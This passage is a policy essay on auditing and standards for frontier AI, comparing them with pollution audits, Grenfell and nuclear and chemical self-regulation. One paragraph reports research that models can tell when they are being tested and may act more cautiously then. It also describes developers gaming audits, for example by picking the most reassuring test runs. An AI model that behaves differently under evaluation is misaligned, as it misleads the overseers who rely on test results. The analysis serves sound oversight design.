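AI tests also lose their value quickly as models improve. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Models score so highly on a saturated test that it can no longer distinguish between them.

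FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so its saturation is not itself a safety problem. But developers often use tests of dangerous abilities to rule out danger. A model that fails an easy virology test, for example, probably can't guide anyone through a difficult experiment. Once every new model passes, the test no longer provides that reassurance, and somebody has to design a harder one or rely on judgement.

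The same model can also get very different scores on one test. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on its interactive puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, using two versions of the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. A safety rule with a threshold of 80% would have to specify which version to use, and a developer would have an incentive to argue for the one that gave its model the lower score.

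METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2026, a correction to METR's modelling cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it called estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. A rule that took effect at a 20-hour horizon would therefore depend on an estimate that METR considers unreliable.

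Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real-world use. The best model did much better than chance, although not as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, noted in February 2026 that this ability had become more common. Unlike a boiler under inspection, a model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, so a good result could be misleading.

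Formal standards take longer to write than some of these tests last. ISO standards usually take 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and ISO normally reviews them every five years. If a committee had started an 18-month project based on FrontierMath's hardest tier when that tier launched, the standard would appear in January 2027, four months after the test became saturated. ASME took about four years to produce its boiler code, but the strength of steel didn't change in that time.

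### Writing rules anyway

One solution is to keep short-lived tests out of the standard. Roberts and Ziosi propose that bodies like ISO write lasting rules on procedures, while faster organisations write the detailed test specifications. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, already produces safety benchmarks that could be used this way. The division is practical, but it makes much of the standard's strictness depend on a document that fewer people scrutinise. If a standard required "current best-practice tests" for biological misuse, a small group of developers could weaken those tests without reopening the standard. The public would need the same rights to comment on the specification as on the standard.

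Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for a particular model becomes outdated when the model changes. Monitoring would also reveal dangers that tests missed. But a developer who relies on monitoring may notice a dangerous use only after it has begun. Monitoring also works poorly for models that anybody can download, because the developer can't see what people do with them.

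They also want an AI standards body to state that its early assessments carry only "provisional confidence". That would be more honest than a simple pass, but customers and politicians may ignore the qualification. France had this problem in 1822, when the engineer Antoine Pauwels built the world's largest gas tank in central Paris. His neighbours feared an explosion, but the government would have had to compensate him for removing the tank, so it introduced safety standards instead, including guide rods and fireproof materials. Fressoz argues that the standards made gas tanks safer but also legitimised huge ones in cities across the country. A provisional AI standard could likewise make it easier to release models whose risks nobody understands.

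Revising the standard on a fixed cycle would keep its tests more current. Hassabis's three-month cycle is fast enough to replace a saturated test, but it leaves outsiders little time to study a draft and would make it hard to compare models tested on different versions. Each revision would also give developers another chance to ask for an easier test. ASME says it issues "code cases" that permit materials and methods the main code does not yet cover. An AI body could take a similar middle course, adding new tests this way but requiring full public comment before it removed an old one or raised a threshold.

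None of these replies settles what a developer should do when the tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous. California required a larger safety margin for boilers of unknown age. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. A standard could require strong safeguards by default until a valid test shows that weaker ones are enough. Developers would pay for more security and lose some sales, and the filters would block some legitimate research. But Aster would have a reason to help build a better test, because it could no longer release the model with weak safeguards while the danger was uncertain.

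## Who checks compliance and who pays the checker

Somebody has to decide whether Aster's new test is valid and whether its safeguards are strong. Companies usually hire an auditor to judge such questions, and the terms of the contract affect the auditor's conclusions.

### Where a company can influence an audit

Suppose Aster hires an auditor to check that its filters stop people from using its model to make a pathogen. When they agree on the scope, Aster could limit the audit to the version it plans to sell. That would leave a serious gap, because the audit would miss the earlier versions that Aster's own staff already use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether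 models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model.

Aster also controls the auditor's access. Brundage notes that outside assessments range from testing the public product to reading training data and internal documents. An auditor with only the public product can see a filter block a dangerous question without learning that Aster's staff have a list of forty ways to get round it.

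If Aster knows the date of the test, it can tighten its filters for that week. If the auditor relies on Aster's own results, Aster can choose which ones to hand over. The auditor then has to judge the results, for example by deciding whether a filter that fails 3% of the time counts as "strong". Even without a bribe, she may give Aster the benefit of the doubt if she hopes to win next year's contract.

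Aster may also influence what the report says. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Finally, the audit may have no consequences if only Aster sees the report, since Aster can ignore it and hire a more lenient auditor next time.

### The trial in Gujarat

Most evidence on whether being paid by the client corrupts auditors comes from scandals, which can't show how common the problem is. The best exception is a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

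Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution board. The board can fine or close a plant that breaks the limits. To guard against bad auditors, the board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

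These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the board's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half under the old rules and randomly selected the rest for four changes:

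- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

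Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

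Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

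The trial can't show which of the changes improved reporting, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Random assignment, payment from a central fund, a higher fee, repeat measurements and rewards for accuracy could each have mattered. Only the rewards began later, and Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that they improved reporting further. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can offset a higher fee with a side payment, and auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency as long as plants choose them. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, so a reformer can't know from it whether the cheapest change would work alone.

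Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI model. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a reading with the same instrument at the same chimney, but two competent, honest laboratories might test an AI model in different ways and get different results. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year, and far fewer organisations can competently test a frontier model. Part of the method would still work for AI. A second team could repeat a fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, using the same software, and at least catch results it couldn't reproduce.

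### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with combustible insulation and, over it, aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The manufacturers of the panels and insulation had test reports or certificates for these products. In September 2024, the public inquiry concluded that these manufacturers had been systematically dishonest.

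Arconic, which made the panels, sold them either flat, for riveting to a wall, or folded into boxes called cassettes. Its own tests from 2005 on showed that cassettes performed much worse in a fire than flat panels. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of this danger. A private certifier, the British Board of Agrément, issued a certificate for the panels without seeing the worst results. The builders used cassettes at Grenfell. Arconic denies that it misled any certifier or customer.

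Celotex, which made most of the insulation, manipulated the test. In 2014 it had a wall containing its product tested with fire-resistant boards placed in critical spots to make sure the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, ran the test. The inquiry found that the laboratory was complicit and that its report did not mention the boards.

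According to the inquiry, the British Board of Agrément was incompetent and too willing to accommodate manufacturers, and it had not managed the conflict between attracting customers and investigating them rigorously. The national body that accredited certifiers had not supervised it well enough. Dangerous products got past the testing laboratory, the certifier and the certifier's supervisor.

Testing doesn't always become lax when manufacturers pay for it. UL charges the companies whose products it tests, but when it tested wood stoves, it also had to satisfy insurers and building inspectors. Buyers of cladding can't easily tell a bad fire test from a good one, because serious fires in tall buildings are rare. Buyers of frontier AI have the same difficulty judging tests for its worst risks.

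The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the certifier a product's full testing history, and that certificates include all the test results supporting them. AI auditors need the same information. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on the same puzzles, which shows how much a developer could gain by running a safety test several ways and submitting only the most reassuring result.

The inquiry also wanted a public construction regulator to issue the certificates. The British government declined, arguing that the regulator would then have its own conflict of interest, because it would be policing certificates it had issued. Moving the work to a public body removes the commercial pressure, but someone still has to check that body's work.

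### Licensed verifiers in American law

US lawmakers are basing AI audits on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed private assessors that Hadfield and others have proposed. In most versions, the developer would choose and pay its IVO.

| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | The largest frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers |
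| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | The state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully shield it |
| California's SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | A state agency sets criteria for IVOs and can suspend them; audits are voluntary |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | A state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity |

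The descriptions of the federal bill and the Connecticut pilot come from AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and the description of AB 1405 comes from CIO Dive. SB 813 became law, although AI Frontiers wrongly reports that it failed. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), records that the governor approved the bill on 9 September and that it became Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also announced the signing in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

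The confusion may come from an earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under that draft, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers removed that protection before passing the bill.

The final law is much weaker for both developers and the public. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify as IVOs, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. IVOs must report their methods and any relevant changes in their funding to the state each year, though they can redact trade secrets and security details.

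SB 813's conflict-of-interest rules bar an IVO from depending on the assessed company for its operations or management, and from accepting a fee that varies with its findings. But the IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates. It could therefore charge Aster the same fee for a pass or a fail and still expect to lose next year's contract if it failed the company. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive to pass their clients, although the pollution board could strike them off for lying.

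One reason to let developers choose their auditors is that an auditor may see secrets worth billions of dollars to a rival, and a company will probably show more to an auditor it has picked. Supporters also count on competition and the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs honest. But the state can't revoke a licence for a false report it never discovers. Although the California law requires the agency to plan for suspending bad IVOs, it doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of their tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

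SAFA's founders already plan for it to set qualifications for auditors. Without new legislation, it could also collect fees from its members and assign each of them an auditor from its list. A developer could reject an auditor on security grounds, but should have to give its reasons to somebody outside the company. Otherwise, it could keep objecting until it got the auditor it wanted.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

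AI Frontiers instead proposes making AI developers buy liability insurance. An IVO that wrongly approves a model may lose some reputation, but an insurer that misjudges one has to pay the claims. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to inspect the developer carefully, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse to cover the worst cases. Hartford's boiler inspectors worked for an insurer with this incentive.

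Hartford also had thousands of explosions to learn from, and no single explosion could bankrupt it. An AI catastrophe might bankrupt every insurer involved, so insurers would cap their payouts, which would weaken their incentive to prevent the worst outcomes.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion a year. If the developer's insurance policy pays out at most $10 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society an average of $5 billion a year, but the insurer could cut the premium by only about $5 million a year. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, neither the developer nor the insurer would have a financial reason to pay for it.

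Nuclear power has had this problem since the 1950s. American reactor operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and they must all contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. The insurance and the fund together cover about $16 billion, and Congress has capped the industry's liability at that total. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. If an accident in the United States cost that much, victims or taxpayers would pay most of it unless Congress made the industry pay more.

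Insurers also need to know roughly how likely a loss is, and nobody can yet estimate that for an AI-assisted pandemic. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. If insurers won't cover these risks, a legal duty to buy insurance would either stop developers from releasing models or push the government into providing the cover. Even where insurers do offer cover, they may not improve safety much. Brundage, who would like insurers to reward higher standards, doubts that cyber insurance has been a great success.

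Mandatory insurance would probably work better for smaller, more frequent losses. An insurer could price the risk that an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, and could require better containment before offering cover. Better containment also makes some larger disasters less likely. Insurance would do much less to prevent dangers that rarely cause small accidents first, such as a model giving someone the last help they need to start an outbreak.

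### A board to set the rules for auditors

Auditors need to agree on what an audit involves, whoever pays them. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and four co-authors argue that publishing auditing standards alone could do harm, because it would fill the field with inconsistent documents that nobody follows. They propose a permanent board to develop auditing methods and update them as AI changes. They also argue that audits should cover the whole development process, not only the finished system.

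In the early 2000s, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a private non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit, inspects their work and can fine them. But Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

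The board's record is mixed. In 46% of the audits its inspectors examined in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and without a board nobody would know the figure. Still, two decades of inspections haven't made careful auditing routine.

An AI board could do the most good by deciding what counts as a valid test and how much access an auditor needs. Aster's biology exam would fail on both points. An auditor could also refuse a client's request by saying that the board's rules forbid it. But developers employ many of the experts who could sit on such a board, so it would need limits on industry seats like those for any safety committee. California has taken a small step in this direction with SB 813, which requires the state to convene working groups that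 include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

Evaluators have also begun to write their own minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association, has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Neither is binding, but readers can use them to compare companies' terms.

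### Evaluators inside the companies

Those terms matter because Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let evaluators work inside their offices. In September, Amodei promised outsiders access similar to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised similar access, and OpenAI said assessors should have editorial independence.

The companies' terms were stricter at first. On 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch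 the evaluators work, which could also make it harder for staff to speak frankly to them.

Anthropic then gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

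OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project due to start in early December. Transluce acknowledges in it that its access is not "employee-like".

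| Evaluator | Access | The developer's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm facts learned from employees unless Apollo can establish them independently |
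| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts | Redactions; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the people with the most worrying information from coming forward. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects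 to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible. That seems fair, since Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Transluce's report will go unredacted to a board-level body, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The public rarely learns this much about the limits of an ordinary company audit.

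The evaluators also differ in what they stand to gain. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not accepting a fee from OpenAI either. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this work. Goodfire's case is less clear because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

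Refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Transluce needs OpenAI's permission for each extension of its access, and OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. The need for renewed access puts these non-profits under the same pressure that the need for the next contract put on Gujarat's auditors, because an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose its access. A central fund would not solve this. An evaluator would need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw after a bad report. A contract could grant that right for several years, or a law could grant it permanently.

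Even then, the developer would decide what to do about the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if they carry little weight in development decisions. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator that could close them read the audits. METR can tell the public that an Anthropic model is dangerous, but somebody else would have to make Anthropic act on that finding.

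## Why members obey voluntary safety rules, or do not

An industry body that finds a member unsafe can give it advice, embarrass its executives in front of their rivals, or expel it. The body usually cannot fine the company or shut down any of its operations. American chemical makers, nuclear utilities and oil companies each turned to self-regulation after a disaster, and companies in the three industries responded to it very differently.

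### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The chemical industry already had a poor reputation, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company could also damage the reputation of careful ones. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that associations imposed such codes only in industries that people distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

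The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care code in the United States in 1989. Every member had to adopt the code's ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which covered pollution, accidents, transport and emergency planning. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for ignoring the code.

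Responsible Care mostly required procedures and set no limits on emissions. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports that larger American factories must file with the government on their releases of listed toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

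Large companies and well-known ones were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to belong. Membership gave them some cover, since people who could not measure emissions could not tell them from cleaner members. In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes and found that such programmes may attract the worse polluters unless they punish members who ignore the code.

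Members also cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members fell behind similar firms by 0.045 standard deviations a year. That gap was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between firms, so there is only weak evidence that membership made companies worse, but stronger evidence that it did not make them better. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large reduction even though its programme had done little to cause it.

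Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If firms that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect a particular plant's emissions. For example, political pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join Responsible Care, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana.

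Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference amounts to about four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the study, covered fewer plants and found increases of 7 to 9% in air pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later study found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

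### Members followed the rules that paid

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. After adjusting for the possibility that more dangerous plants were more likely to join, however, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

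That estimate is uncertain. It rests on 304 accidents and is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The main method also relies on the share of a company's emissions that federal rules already required it to cut. Companies with a high share had less to lose by joining, but they may also have handled more dangerous chemicals or employed more engineers, which could affect their accident rates whether or not they joined.

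If the benefit was real, the likely reason is that preventing accidents saves companies money. A serious accident costs a company compensation, insurance and lost production, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that closer attention from senior managers is a fairly cheap way to prevent one. Responsible Care got that attention by making chief executives sign reports and face their counterparts at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often meant buying new equipment, and for chemicals the government did not regulate, it might save the company nothing. Members seem to have followed the parts of the code that were in their own interest anyway.

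The association tried to tighten the programme. From 1996 people from other chemical companies reviewed members' procedures, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) note in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that these reviews were not audits. When campaigners contacted plants in 1998, only a quarter were willing and able to share the information that Responsible Care required them to make public. In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outsiders. An official told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 members had to obtain certificates and renew them every three years.

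On average, third-party certification had no measurable effect on plants' emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically significant effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in a 2014 draft, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents at 1,136 plants. The certificates covered management systems, so a plant could keep one without reducing its emissions. On accidents, Li and coauthors suggest that plants were already as careful as self-interest made them. They also found no significant benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010, so any earlier improvement may have stopped, or other plants may have caught up.

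Outside checks were among the remedies that critics of Responsible Care had most wanted. Responsible Care's experience suggests that SAFA's list of qualified auditors will achieve little unless SAFA's standards require results that auditors can measure and members face consequences for missing them.

### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators. By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with an American nuclear plant joined.

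About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers from other utilities, who know how a well-run control room looks and are hard to fool. The team watches operators, interviews managers and compares the plant with the best practice in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the grade in private.

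INPO also gathers the chief executives once a year and shows them how every plant scored, so an executive with a bad grade is exposed to the few dozen people whose professional opinion matters most to him. The public does not see the grades. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents people who live near a reactor from learning whether the industry considers it badly run.

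INPO's grades also affect a utility's costs. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would risk losing that cover. The insured utilities help pay for reactor damage caused by another's carelessness, so each had a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants. They also expected another meltdown to turn the public against all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees attributes much of the institute's success to this shared vulnerability.

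### Peach Bottom and the limits of embarrassment

Peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric Company plant in Pennsylvania. Rees reports that INPO's inspectors repeatedly criticised how the company ran the plant, but that its executives did little. Operators slept on duty, and some played video games in the control room. When the NRC learned of the sleeping in March 1987, it ordered the plant to shut down.

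INPO became much more effective after the order. It judged Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan inadequate, and in January 1988 INPO's president sent the company a letter calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's chairman and president left soon afterwards, and the plant restarted in 1989. INPO had identified the bad management long before the regulator acted, but the executives could ignore INPO while their reactors were earning money. The NRC could close the plant over sleeping operators but was less well placed to tell the company that its leaders were the problem.

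King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has twice shown the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) INPO's assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's inspectors could remain colleagues giving advice because everyone knew the NRC might step in.

INPO's effect is difficult to measure. Automatic emergency shutdowns, a useful warning sign, fell from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. But every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this problem as one reason for studying Responsible Care, which only some companies joined.

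The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island. Utilities had a strong commercial reason to avoid breakdowns too, because an idle reactor can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day in replacement electricity. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. A better-run plant was usually both safer and more profitable, so most of what INPO asked utilities to do was in their financial interest.

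Even INPO's training programme, one of its most admired activities, eventually gained legal backing. In 1985 the NRC held off writing its own training rules and relied on INPO to accredit the utilities' courses. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993.

INPO and the NRC can both miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. Inspectors from both organisations had visited the plant regularly.

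Peer pressure alone therefore cannot explain the industry's improvement. It probably helped, since federal regulation had not prevented Three Mile Island, and INPO spread practical knowledge that an agency checking for legal violations would not have. But it worked alongside costly breakdowns, joint insurance and a government that could close a plant.

### An oil lobby that wrote the safety rules

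In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil from BP's well poured into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. President Obama appointed a national commission, which sharply criticized the American Petroleum Institute (API) in its January 2011 report. The API writes technical standards for drilling and is also the oil industry's main lobbyist.

The commission concluded that these two jobs conflicted. API regularly opposed government safety rules that would have raised its members' costs. Its own standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had copied many of those standards into its regulations, so lenient API standards could weaken federal law too.

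In 1991, for example, the department considered requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management system. API offered to write a voluntary guide instead and published it in 1993. The department encouraged companies to follow the guide but did not make it compulsory until after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, 17 years later.

Companies could satisfy even the compulsory rules with paperwork alone. In June 2010 members of Congress compared the Gulf spill response plans that large oil companies had filed. Long passages were nearly identical, and several plans discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

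After the spill, the Interior Department made API's guide compulsory within months and later required operators to hire accredited outside auditors. It also broke up its old drilling regulator, which had both policed oil companies and collected revenue from them. Congress passed no broad law on drilling safety. The department tightened its rules on well control in 2016, loosened them in 2019 under a new administration and restored some of them in 2023.

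The commission also wanted the industry to create its own safety institute and studied INPO closely as a model. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, it also looked to Responsible Care, although nobody at the time had shown that Responsible Care or any similar programme reduced accidents. The commission recognised that INPO would be hard to copy because oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology. It insisted that the new institute be separate from API.

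In 2011, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute (API). The centre collects safety data from its members and accredits the auditors that the government requires. No comparable spill has happened in American waters since, but large blowouts were rare before 2010 too, so this is weak evidence that the centre works.

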